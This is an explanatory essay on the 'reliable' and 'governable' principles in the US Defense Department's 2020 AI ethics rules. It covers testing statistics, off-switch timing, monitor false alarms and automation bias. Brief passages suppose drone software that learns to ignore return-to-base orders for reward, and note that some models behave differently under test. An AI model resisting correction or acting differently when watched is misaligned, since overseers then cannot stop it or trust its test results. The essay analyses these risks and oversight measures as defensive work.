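# Reliability and Governability in the US Defense Department's 2020 AI Ethical Principles

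## What are the 2020 principles and who wrote them?

The US Defense Department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence are five short statements about how the American military should design, test and use AI. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted them in February 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. They were the department's first official principles of this kind, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). The department has called itself the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025.

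The deputy secretary of defense later gave the date of adoption as 21 February 2020, in a Defense Department memorandum (2021). Officials announced the principles on 24 February, and the department published the text the same day in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. In a line each, they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
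- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: AI has "explicit, well-defined uses," and its safety, security and effectiveness undergo "testing and assurance" within those uses, throughout the systems' "entire life-cycles."
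- Governable: the department designs AI to fulfill its intended function and to notice and avoid consequences that nobody intended, and it keeps a way to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior."

The "reliable" and "governable" principles deal most directly with systems that go wrong. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, paraphrased the board's version of them in *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019). It said that a system should do what its makers programmed it to do, in the setting they programmed it for, and that there should be fail-safes for when it acts unexpectedly.

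All five principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses. Non-combat uses include intelligence analysis, logistics, predicting when an aircraft part will fail, humanitarian relief, training, and choosing whom to promote. The board also defined AI broadly, to include older software that follows hand-written rules as well as machine learning, in which a program learns from data. The same sentence about deactivation therefore has to apply to an armed drone and to a program that ranks officers for promotion, which partly explains why it is so general. PBS reported that Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's AI center, told reporters the principles were broad on purpose because specific restrictions could go out of date and constrain soldiers.

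### The board, the center and the consultation

The Defense Innovation Board is an independent federal advisory committee. Its members came from technology companies, universities and think tanks, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The board could only make recommendations, and its short report, *AI Principles* (2019), left the department "sole responsibility" for what to do with them. The board's science and technology subcommittee did the drafting with Heather Roff, an outside expert who joined the board for the project.

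The department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to get AI into use faster, and put Shanahan in charge of it, under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. Schmidt said that his board had "a little bit of a role" in suggesting the center, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. When Esper adopted the principles, the center also became the focal point for coordinating how the department carried them out.

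The department gave the board its assignment in July 2018, and the work took 15 months. A department working group began meeting in August, with people from about 25 organizations, including all the armed services, the general counsel's office and the Joint Staff. Officials from partner countries also took part. In October, the board approved a plan for public meetings and expert roundtables, as Inside Defense's *Pentagon tech advisers plan public listening tour* reported.

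The board held its first expert meeting at Harvard on 22 January 2019, during a federal government shutdown. It had to cancel the accompanying public session because a federal advisory committee must announce its public meetings in the Federal Register, and the Register's office was closed. The board held the two remaining public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon University in March and at Stanford in April, each alongside closed meetings with experts. It also received nearly 200 pages of written comments from the public.

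The Defense Innovation Board counted more than 100 participating experts from inside and outside the department. The supporting document to its *AI Principles* report lists among them Yann LeCun of Facebook; Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI; an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross; and the Silicon Valley lead of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Before voting on the draft, the board also tested it through exercises. In a classified "red team" session, participants looked for weak points as an opponent would. In a table-top exercise, participants talked through how the principles would work in realistic policy scenarios. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft in a separate session. The board wrote that their comments had pointed to operational problems the principles might make worse, and that it refined its recommendations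 in response.

The Defense Innovation Board voted unanimously to recommend the principles at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, according to the Defense Department's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Esper adopted the five principles four months later, after the department edited their wording.

The board noted that the people it consulted did not necessarily endorse the result. One of them was Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare. When the department announced the principles, she told reporters that she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project," and pointed out that the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. Her objection is fair, but it applies to "responsible" and "traceable," the two principles that contain the word. "Reliable" and "governable" use "defined" and "unintended" instead,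 which are also open to interpretation because they depend on how someone defines the uses and what someone intended.

At the February 2020 announcement, officials told reporters that the department would not field systems that failed to meet the principles. The department did not yet have a test for whether a given system met them. Officials said detailed guidance on matters such as building and testing algorithms and training operators was still to come, and they would not name who was leading that work. For companies, Shanahan had in mind "non-obligatory language in contracts," Nextgov reported, and he was not proposing enforcement at the start.

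### Why the department wanted principles

The Defense Department adopted the principles partly because it had promised them. It approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018 and issued an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department undertook to set out "guiding principles for using AI in a lawful and ethical manner." Congress also gave a senior official the job of coordinating the department's work on AI, in section 238 of the defense authorization act for 2019. That job included developing "appropriate ethical, legal and other policies" for the use of AI in operations. The board described its own work as support for that mandate.

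The other part is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks 'Ethical Principles' for AI Use* reports that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on the program in May 2018, and that Google then declined to renew the contract. The department turned to the board in July.

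Accounts differ in how much they emphasize the revolt at Google as a cause of the principles. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* reports that Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, asked for the principles after the revolt. Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director, said that the demand came from within the department, and from Deasy in particular. But he also expected a published list to ease suspicion in Silicon Valley, as he explained in Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019). At the 2020 announcement, Shanahan said that if the principles had existed when Maven began, "maybe we would have had a different outcome" (The Malaysian Insight, 2020). Winning back engineers was a stated aim of the project.

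The board gave other reasons. Little was known about how AI systems would behave when combined with one another and with older equipment. Norms for military AI were still unsettled, and the board wanted democratic countries to shape them before authoritarian ones did. It also wanted people in the department to trust AI enough to use it.

This last motive appears throughout the project. Esper's statement on the day of the announcement opened with the need to "accelerate the adoption of AI." The board wrote that it had designed its principles neither to gloss over disputes "nor restrict the Department's capabilities." Its members saw testing and the power to deactivate systems as ways to let people move faster with some confidence. That is a respectable view of safety, but it means that nobody involved was offering the principles as a list of things the military must not build.

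### What rules already existed

The board said it meant to address only new questions that the department's existing framework might not cover.

The oldest part of that framework is the law of war, the body of treaties and customary rules on how states may fight. Its obligations fall on people rather than weapons, so a commander who uses a machine to select targets must still follow the rules on protecting civilians. The department's lawyers also review new weapons before it acquires them to check, for example, that they are not inherently indiscriminate. The department's *Law of War Manual* had already listed possible precautions for people who use autonomous weapons, such as monitoring the weapon while it operates and building in a mechanism that deactivates it after a set time.

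The department has also long tested its equipment during development and again under conditions as close as possible to real operations. The board's favorite example of what this testing culture can achieve was the Navy's nuclear-powered fleet, which had operated for more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident that harmed human health or marine life. The comparison makes AI look somewhat easier to test than it is, because a reactor does not learn from new data. The board conceded that established test methods were insufficient for some systems that do.

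The nearest thing to an AI policy was Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012. Its purpose was to reduce failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could lead to "unintended engagements," or attacks nobody meant to make. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a more flexible standard than the human veto over a machine's actions in combat that Defense One described. It also covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets with no further human action. The directive applied to weapons, with or without AI, and did not address AI as such, a gap the 2020 principles filled. Software like Maven's, which sorted video for human analysts, fell outside the directive, as did other uses ranging from maintenance forecasts to personnel decisions.

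### Some terms

A few technical words recur whenever officials discuss "reliable" and "governable." Suppose the Air Force buys a program that finds trucks in drone video.

*Test and evaluation* means measuring how a system performs under known conditions, then judging its risks and usefulness from the results. The Air Force might run the program on 10,000 labeled images, count its mistakes, and decide whether analysts can tolerate that many.

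*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. If the contract requires the program to find 95 percent of trucks in daylight, verification shows whether it does.

*Validation* means checking that the system does what its users need, in the most realistic setting available. The program may pass verification and still fail validation, because the analysts do most of their work at dusk.

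An *accident* is harm that nobody intended. It can come from a failure in the system, from its use outside the conditions its makers designed and tested it for, or from its interaction with people and other systems. For example, the Air Force might train the program on desert footage and then use it over snow, where it labels a school bus as a military truck and a pilot attacks the bus.

*Loss of control* is a harder term because people use it in two senses. In the first, events move too fast or grow too complex for anyone to correct them in time. Two rival states' cyber-defense programs might respond to each other within milliseconds and start a conflict before any officer had read the first alert. The board called this kind of outcome a "flash war." In the second sense, the system itself acts against correction. Drone software rewarded in training for completing missions might learn to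 ignore the order to return to base, because it would lose the reward by returning early. An off switch would still work in the cyber example if someone could reach it soon enough, but a faster operator would not help with the drone, because its software has learned to defeat the order that is supposed to stop it.

The 2012 directive uses the same phrase with yet another meaning. In a passage that Lawfare reproduces, it refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," meaning that an enemy or a hacker takes over a weapon. This is a security problem in which someone still controls the weapon, namely the person who seized it.

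## What does "reliable" require?

The adopted version of "reliable" is a single sentence. It requires the department to state what an AI system is for, and to test the system's safety, security and effectiveness within those stated uses for as long as the system exists.

Under the principle, the Air Force would write down that its drone video program marks possible trucks for an analyst to check, and would test how well the program does that. If an officer then used the program to choose targets, those test results would no longer apply. The Defense Innovation Board called this "off-label use," a term borrowed from medicine, and suggested that for some systems the department should record who used them and for what purpose.

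Safety, security and effectiveness call for different tests. Safety concerns harm to people and equipment, security concerns tampering and deception, and effectiveness concerns whether the program does its job. A program for finding trucks may be secure and still miss half of them. The principle requires the department to test for all three but sets no pass marks, so the department decides how good the results must be. The board thought the standard should depend on the stakes, and wrote that where no life, well-being or property is at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required." *Assurance* here means the overall case for trusting a system, which rests on test results and on things like design documents and monitoring.

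The words "entire life-cycles" mean that the duty continues after a system enters service. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) recommends practices for national security agencies to follow from early design through maintenance and "technical refresh," and it counts monitoring as part of fielding a system. Ordinary vehicles need maintenance too, but a mechanic tries to return a vehicle to the condition in which it passed its tests, whereas engineers who retrain a model put it into a condition that nobody has tested yet.

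### From "domain of use" to "uses"

The sentence the board recommended in October 2019 is close to the one in the Defense Department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, but the department changed some of the most important words.

| | Board's text, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must define | "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
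| What the tests cover | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| The duty | "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |

Neither the department's announcement nor the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *A Closer Look*, which printed the new text, explains these edits. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) are little help, because they record that the discussion before the vote "swirled around the 'off switch question,'" which concerns the "governable" principle. Any account of what the changes mean is therefore an inference from the wording.

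A *domain of use* is the set of tasks and conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system. "Finding trucks in drone video" is a use, while "finding trucks in daylight video of open desert, from this camera, at this height" is a domain of use. When the Air Force moves the program from the desert to the snow, the domain changes but the use does not, so an official could say that the Air Force had tested the program within its defined use and was still employing it there.

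The department probably did not intend that. An office can still write the conditions into its definition of a use. But the adopted wording, unlike the board's, does not point to the conditions, so their inclusion depends on the judgment of whoever writes the definition. One advantage of the plural is that a list of uses suits software that does several jobs.

The second edit replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness." A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs are strange or an enemy has interfered with them, whereas an effective system does the job its users need done. A system that finds trucks might be very effective on average and still fail whenever a driver ties a few branches to the roof. "Effectiveness" is a familiar word in military testing, so the department may only have been adopting its testers' language, and it may have thought that "security" already covered interference.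 The new word also adds a requirement, because a robust system can be useless. But "robustness" was the word in the sentence that covered surprises, and the board attached some importance to it, since it also recommended a research program and an annual conference on "AI safety, security, and robustness."

The change in wording strengthens the requirement in one way and weakens it in another. "Will" is firmer than "should," but "subject to testing" is weaker than "tested and assured," because even a system that fails all its tests has been subject to testing.

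Some engineers outside the department still work from the older text. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke et al., 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, says the department's principle requires systems to be "robust" within a "defined domain of use."

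### Why learning systems strain the principle

The board began its explanation of "reliable" by saying that AI should have to pass tests like any other equipment. Most of the explanation was about why this would be difficult.

Sometimes nobody can define a system's domain of use. The board was thinking mainly of systems that keep learning while in use, a practice engineers call *online learning*. If the truck-finder adjusts itself to each day's video, the program that flies on Friday differs from the one that passed its tests on Monday. The board wrote that established test methods fall short here partly because defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult." It concluded that some verification would have to happen within the system itself while it runs. That could disrupt the department's legal reviews of new weapons.

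One answer is to stop the learning before deployment. The board called such models "frozen" and thought they could be verified to some extent, though this too would require new techniques. But frozen models can still fail because of *distributional shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The board defined the term more narrowly in a footnote citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Its definition covers a system that keeps learning in the field and picks up unwanted behavior because the field differs from its training environment. This leaves out the simpler case in which a frozen model fails because its surroundings look different from its training data, as snow does from sand.

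Commanders will also want to update models in the field. If the enemy repaints its trucks, for example, a unit might retrain its model over a weekend with new pictures. The earlier tests would not cover the retrained model. The board warned that without automatic checks on the new data and on the choice of model, the department "risks aggregating errors" across its applications.

Testers need correct answers, which engineers call *ground truth*, to compare with the program's answers, and these do not always exist. An analyst can look at a picture and see whether it contains a truck. But if a program estimates a 30 percent chance of an ambush on a road and the commander sends the convoy another way, nobody will find out whether the estimate was right. The board raised this problem for predictive software in particular, and added that the department may also be unable to check the new data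 the software keeps receiving.

A system can also score well on the wrong measure. If engineers reward the truck-finder for every truck it finds but forget to penalize false alarms, it will learn to report trucks that aren't there, and testers who score it the same way will give it full marks. The board asked for specific, objective performance measures, chosen with such mistakes in mind.

The most serious difficulty is that the department plans to use its AI programs together. The truck-finder might feed a program that tracks convoys, which might feed another that recommends where to send patrols. The board said that testers should examine the whole arrangement, including what happens when one part fails, but admitted that this "may in fact be impossible" because nobody can test or simulate so many possible states faithfully.

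Ten programs that can each be in any of ten conditions have ten billion possible combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 300 years, so testers would use a sample. A sample can give a good estimate of how often common events happen, but it is likely to miss the one rare combination that causes a disaster.

This is surprising in a document that recommends testing and assuring all the department's AI systems. The board could accept it because it offered the principles as a goal. The department made them a commitment by writing "will," so the softer phrase "subject to testing" may be useful here, because the department can always test a network of systems, even if it can never assure the network.

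The board's first remedy was to write down every assumption about the data, sensors, surroundings and other systems involved, so that people notice when one stops being true. It said testers should feed systems abnormal inputs to check that their behavior does not change drastically. For systems that keep learning, it suggested automatic probes, which regularly give the system hypothetical cases and record its answers to track how it is changing. It also hoped for better simulation, red teams that adapt as they go, and AI that can explain its recommendations. It wanted quick, repeated rounds of testing throughout a system's life, and noted that this would make the cost of keeping some systems in service harder to estimate.

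Three of its formal recommendations address the same problem. The department should create reliability benchmarks, including comparisons with human performance. It should improve its test procedures and build new infrastructure where needed. It should also sort its uses of AI by risk, so that mature technology in low-risk jobs can be adopted quickly and everything else gets more scrutiny. The Defense Innovation Board planned to continue this work itself. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020), from a meeting ten days after officials announced the principles, list AI testing, verification and validation among its upcoming projects.

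These measures are sensible, and most of them make failures easier to find, but none makes it possible to test ten billion combinations. Sorting uses by risk may be the most valuable because it helps the department decide where its testers should spend their time. The department has since cut the number of testers.

### What a clean test record proves

Even when the domain is clear and the model is frozen, good test results prove less than they seem to. To show that its truck-finder fails on fewer than one image in 1,000, for example, the Air Force would have to test it on thousands of images, even if it made no mistakes.

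If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n images right in a row is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, this chance drops below 5 percent when n reaches 2,995. So after about 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high or higher would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. In general, after n trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

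A single mistake raises the requirement from 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Strictly speaking, retraining the model resets the count to zero, although engineers may have good reasons to think a small update changed little.

By the same shortcut, the Navy's 6,900 reactor-years without a harmful accident alone show only that the rate is below about one accident in 2,300 reactor-years. The Navy can be more confident than that because its engineers understand how nuclear reactors work and fail. Engineers understand far less about why a neural network gives a particular answer, so they have to rely much more on the count of uses without a failure.

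The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Three thousand frames from one afternoon's flight are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because they share the same light, ground and probably trucks. Testers also have to assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in service, and some recent models do not.

Now suppose the program passes, and that it really does fail on only 0.1 percent of images within its domain. In service, though, 10 percent of the images come from outside the domain. They show snow or smoke, or come from an unfamiliar camera, and the program fails on 20 percent of them. The overall failure rate is

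0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2.1 percent, which is 21 times the rate that the tests found. Some 96 percent of the failures come from the images outside the domain. More testing inside the domain would hardly help, since even a program that was perfect there would fail 2 percent of the time overall. To keep the overall rate below 0.2 percent, the Air Force would have to hold the share of outside images to about half of one percent.

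The numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever a system does much worse outside its domain than inside it. How often the system leaves its domain then matters most, and testing within the domain cannot measure that. Someone has to study the operations, or build a system that detects unfamiliar inputs. The board covered this kind of detection under "governable."

In this example, the Air Force meets the testing requirement of "reliable" as the board worded it, because it tested the program within its domain of use. Its mistake was to use the program elsewhere. The adopted wording could be stricter. If the defined use is simply "finding trucks in drone video," then it includes finding trucks in snow, and the Air Force should have tested for that. A vague definition makes it easier to claim that a system is still within its defined use, but it also gives anyone who takes the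 adopted wording seriously much more to test.

### Can a general-purpose model have defined uses?

A truck-finder has an obvious job, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write and analyze text on almost any subject. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot what military applications such models might have, then assessed its answers. They concluded that the ability to summarize and generate text directly supports many of those applications. A tester would struggle to list all the uses of such a model, because a couple of basic abilities can be applied to an open-ended number of jobs.

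The department has made these models available through its portal, GenAI.mil, to almost everyone who works for it: more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, a senior official had said that more than two million people used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

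A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work," and said that people should be able to use whichever model they prefer for a task. Office software is normally offered this way, but it means that users define the use when they type.

The public descriptions of these tools do not fill the gap. The department expects ChatGPT to help with unclassified documents in the broad fields of planning, policy, logistics and administration. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reported that the models on the portal would have safeguards to support "all lawful uses." That phrase describes what users may do, but a tester could not design a test from it. The models' security clearance, Impact Level 5, concerns the protection of sensitive unclassified data and not whether their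 answers are correct. In February 2026 the department used "reliability" to mean availability when it praised the portal's "proven reliability, evidenced by its 100% uptime," in a statement quoted in JBizNews' *War Department to partner with OpenAI to integrate ChatGPT into GenAI.mil*.

Researchers have begun to test language models on military material. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, based on the legal and ethical doctrine that governs American military operations. It found that 21 commercial and open-source models varied considerably in how well they followed the doctrine and that some failures were systematic. The paper calls for military-specific evaluation before anyone uses such models in critical missions. *SALUTE* (2026), a set of training data and tests for defense language models, observes that earlier resources often covered a single task,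 such as extracting military events from text, and did not measure a broad understanding of defense language.

This work is useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but it is weak evidence about any particular use. A model that scores very well on questions about doctrine may still get a logistics officer's fuel estimate wrong, and newer models with higher scores will not change that. The benchmark questions and the officer's requests come from different populations, so the 3,000-trial calculation for one does not apply to the other.

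The natural reply is that the department should define uses for each application rather than for the underlying model. Vincent's article mentions filling out travel forms as a repeatable job that employees could set up in ChatGPT. That use is explicit, its inputs are fairly predictable, and it has right answers. A tester could have the tool fill out forms for 3,000 old itineraries and count the mistakes. The plural "uses" in the adopted text fits this approach well, as does the department's existing method of tracking its AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, defines a "use case" as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. Officials told the auditors that the department had 378 use cases as of February 2026.

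This reply is convincing for tools like the travel form. But many applications may share one model, and when the supplier updates it, all their test records go out of date at once. The reply is also less convincing for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, which GAO found among the use cases it examined. An office can define an agent's goal exactly and still not know which steps the agent will take to reach it, so even a single application can have too many states to test.

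The reply does not cover the open chat window, because two million people in a week bring far more kinds of task than any office could define and test. The department could restrict the window to a list of approved tasks, but that would remove much of its appeal. Or it could rely on users to check what they get, citing the board's view that low-stakes uses need little assurance. That is reasonable for a sergeant tidying a memo, but an officer can use the same window to plan a supply convoy, where the stakes are higher.

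## What does "governable" require?

Testing under the "reliable" principle finds some failures before a system enters service, and the "governable" principle deals with those that testing misses. The Defense Innovation Board expected such failures, writing that AI systems "will fail to achieve their stated function" and might fail in surprising ways.

The sentence that the Defense Department adopted contains five demands. For a drone that carries supplies between two bases, they would mean roughly this:

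- The drone must fulfill its intended function, which is to deliver the supplies.
- It must be able to detect unintended consequences. For example, it should notice that its route is about to cross the approach to a civilian airport.
- It must be able to avoid those consequences, in this case by flying around the airport.
- If the drone shows unintended behavior, there must be a way to disengage it, so that it gives up the delivery and flies home or hands control to a pilot.
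- Or there must be a way to deactivate it, by landing it and switching it off.

The principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behavior. On a literal reading, a system that can break off a task but has no off switch meets this requirement.

The detection and avoidance clause covers unintended "consequences," whereas the deactivation clause covers unintended "behavior," and either can occur without the other. Suppose the drone flies exactly as its designers meant it to, but the enemy works out from its regular flights where the second base is. That consequence is unintended, but the behavior is not, so the deactivation clause does not clearly apply. The clause does apply to a drone that strays over empty desert, even if it does no harm there.

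### Disengaging and deactivating

Disengaging a system means making it break off a task or hand the task back to a person while the system keeps running. Deactivating it means shutting down the whole system, or at least the function that has gone wrong. The principle does not define either word, but the Defense Department's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction for weapons. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input." Its controls must also give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions." Because this wording covers individual functions, an operator could switch off automatic firing and leave the radar on.

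The distinction carries over easily to office systems and to cyber tools, which the directive excludes.

| | Disengaging | Deactivating |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defense weapon | It breaks off its attack on one radar contact and waits for an operator to identify the contact | The operator switches off automatic firing, or the whole launcher |
| Cyber tool that isolates infected computers | It stops cutting computers off and passes its list of suspects to an analyst | An administrator ends the program and cancels its access to the network |
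| Office agent that fills out travel claims | It leaves a claim unfinished and returns it to the employee | The office withdraws the agent from everyone who uses it |

Disengaging a system is usually less disruptive than deactivating it and easier to undo, but it leaves the faulty system running, and someone has to trust that system to stay disengaged.

### What the board wanted engineers to build

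The board wanted each system's designers and users to have a list of the ways it could fail and how much harm each failure could do. Its examples included enemy attacks, influences the designers had left out of their model, and mistakes in how people and machines work together. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 already had a similar list, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when the directive came out. That list includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys. The board's list adds "the ability of the system to modify itself."

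It also asked for isolation and graceful failure in complex systems. Isolation keeps a fault in one program from spreading to the others. If the truck-finder fails, for example, the program that tracks convoys should be able to cut it off and continue with other data. A system fails gracefully if it loses its abilities in a planned order rather than all at once. For example, a drone that loses its camera can still hold its altitude and fly home.

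Elsewhere in its report, the board pointed to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices reach a set threshold. A military version might limit how much force a system can use, disconnect cyber systems from one another, or require new authorization at several stages of an operation.

Engineers would also have to build systems that monitor themselves. The board wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something," and to detect when they have left their domain of use. A system that detects this should halt or "reach back" to a human operator for guidance. The board thought this mattered less for mature, low-risk uses.

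This kind of detection would help with the truck-finder, which failed on 2.1 percent of images overall because a tenth of them came from outside its domain. If a monitor caught nine in ten of the outside images and sent them to an analyst, the program's undetected failures would fall to

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0029

or about 0.3 percent of all images. The analyst would have to examine 9 percent of the images, plus any that the monitor flagged by mistake.

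Interruptions can affect what a system learns, so systems that keep learning also need *safe interruptibility*, which means that they do not learn to avoid or seek interruption by their operators. The board asked for this property and cited research showing that some systems can have it.

The board ended its discussion by saying that if deploying a system "to its full extent" may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the department "should not use that system." The adopted principle contains no statement this blunt.

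### A time budget

An off switch helps only if it works before the harm happens. Someone or something has to detect the fault, decide to act and send a command, and then the system has to stop:

detection + decision + transmission + stopping < time until harm

Suppose the supply drone veers toward a fuel depot that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its monitor takes 3 seconds to detect the fault, the operator takes 6 to decide, the command takes 1 to arrive, and the drone takes 0.5 to stop. The total is 10.5 seconds, so the drone hits the depot 2.5 seconds before it would have stopped. An automatic shutdown on board takes only 3.5 seconds because it doesn't involve the operator or the radio link.

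The numbers are invented, but 6 seconds is not a slow decision for a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how people identify aircraft from the shape of their wings and tails, and allowed 7 or 10 seconds for each. To save the depot, the operator would have to decide in less than 3.5 seconds. Better sensors alone would be unlikely to save it, because detection would have to take less than half a second.

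The board argued about this problem in public. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the discussion seemed to focus on whether weapons would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat their purpose. The board settled on an off switch that might have to work automatically, and its draft allowed for "human or automated" shutdown. The adopted sentence does not specify who or what stops the system.

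Besides using automation, engineers can meet the budget by lengthening the time until serious harm, as a circuit breaker does. Suppose a cyber tool is limited to isolating one computer every 6 seconds. If it malfunctions, it can wrongly isolate two computers in the 10.5 seconds a person needs to stop it, whereas a tool without the limit might isolate thousands. The limit also slows the tool's response to a real attack.

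### Most alarms are false

Automatic shutdown depends on a monitor that can tell a malfunction from normal behavior, and this is harder than it sounds when malfunctions are rare. Suppose that 1 mission in 1,000 malfunctions, and that the monitor catches 95 percent of malfunctions but also raises an alarm on 2 percent of normal missions. Out of 100,000 missions, 100 malfunction and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are normal, and the monitor raises 1,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

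95 / (95 + 1,998) = 0.045

or about 1 in 22.

If every alarm shut down the system, the department would lose 21 good missions for each faulty one it stopped. Shutting down on every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping a faulty mission prevents more than 21 times the harm that losing a good one causes. A supply drone might pass this test, since a needless landing does little harm and a crash into a fuel depot does a great deal. An air-defense battery probably would not, because an enemy missile might get through while the battery was off.

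The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to just under 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be real. By the 3/n shortcut, testers would need more than 3,000 normal missions without a false alarm to show a rate that low.

Another option is to require two monitors to agree. If their errors were independent, they would raise a false alarm on only 0.04 percent of normal missions and still catch 90 percent of malfunctions. About 69 percent of their alarms would be real. But two monitors trained on the same desert footage will probably make the same errors in snow.

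The limited time is a reason to shut the system down automatically, while the false alarms are a reason to ask a person first. Treating disengagement and deactivation as separate steps addresses both concerns. The monitor can disengage the system automatically in 3.5 seconds, and a person can then take several minutes to decide whether to deactivate it. A false alarm then pauses the mission briefly instead of ending it.

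Some evidence for this approach comes from office-style work. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI models supervised other AI agents and stepped in when a task seemed to be going wrong. Four of the five supervisors rarely raised false alarms, but the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. These interventions did almost no damage. In most of them, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent, which then finished its task.

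This is encouraging for uses where interruptions do little harm, but weak evidence about weapons. False alarms outnumber real ones when failures are rare, and here failures were common, since the agents succeeded in only 25 of 87 runs. Even a complete absence of false alarms in those 25 runs would have shown only that a supervisor's false-alarm rate was below about 12 percent. The two best supervisors also wrote roughly six to nine times as much reasoning at each checkpoint as GPT-6.1 Sol, another of the five, and a weapon's time limits may not allow that.

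### Do human supervisors step in?

Even a person who has time to act may trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

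Their main military example is the Patriot, an Army air-defense system that can fire automatically while a person can still halt the engagement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Army guidance had made automatic operation the default, and critics said training had emphasized rote drills over judgment. The operators had the power that the deactivation clause calls for, but it did not prevent the deaths.

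Later experiments have given very different results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian ally, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, having warned earlier that it could be wrong. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

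The participants were unsure of their own memories, though, and never learned whether they had been right. Deferring to a second opinion under those conditions is not very foolish.

In the aircraft experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

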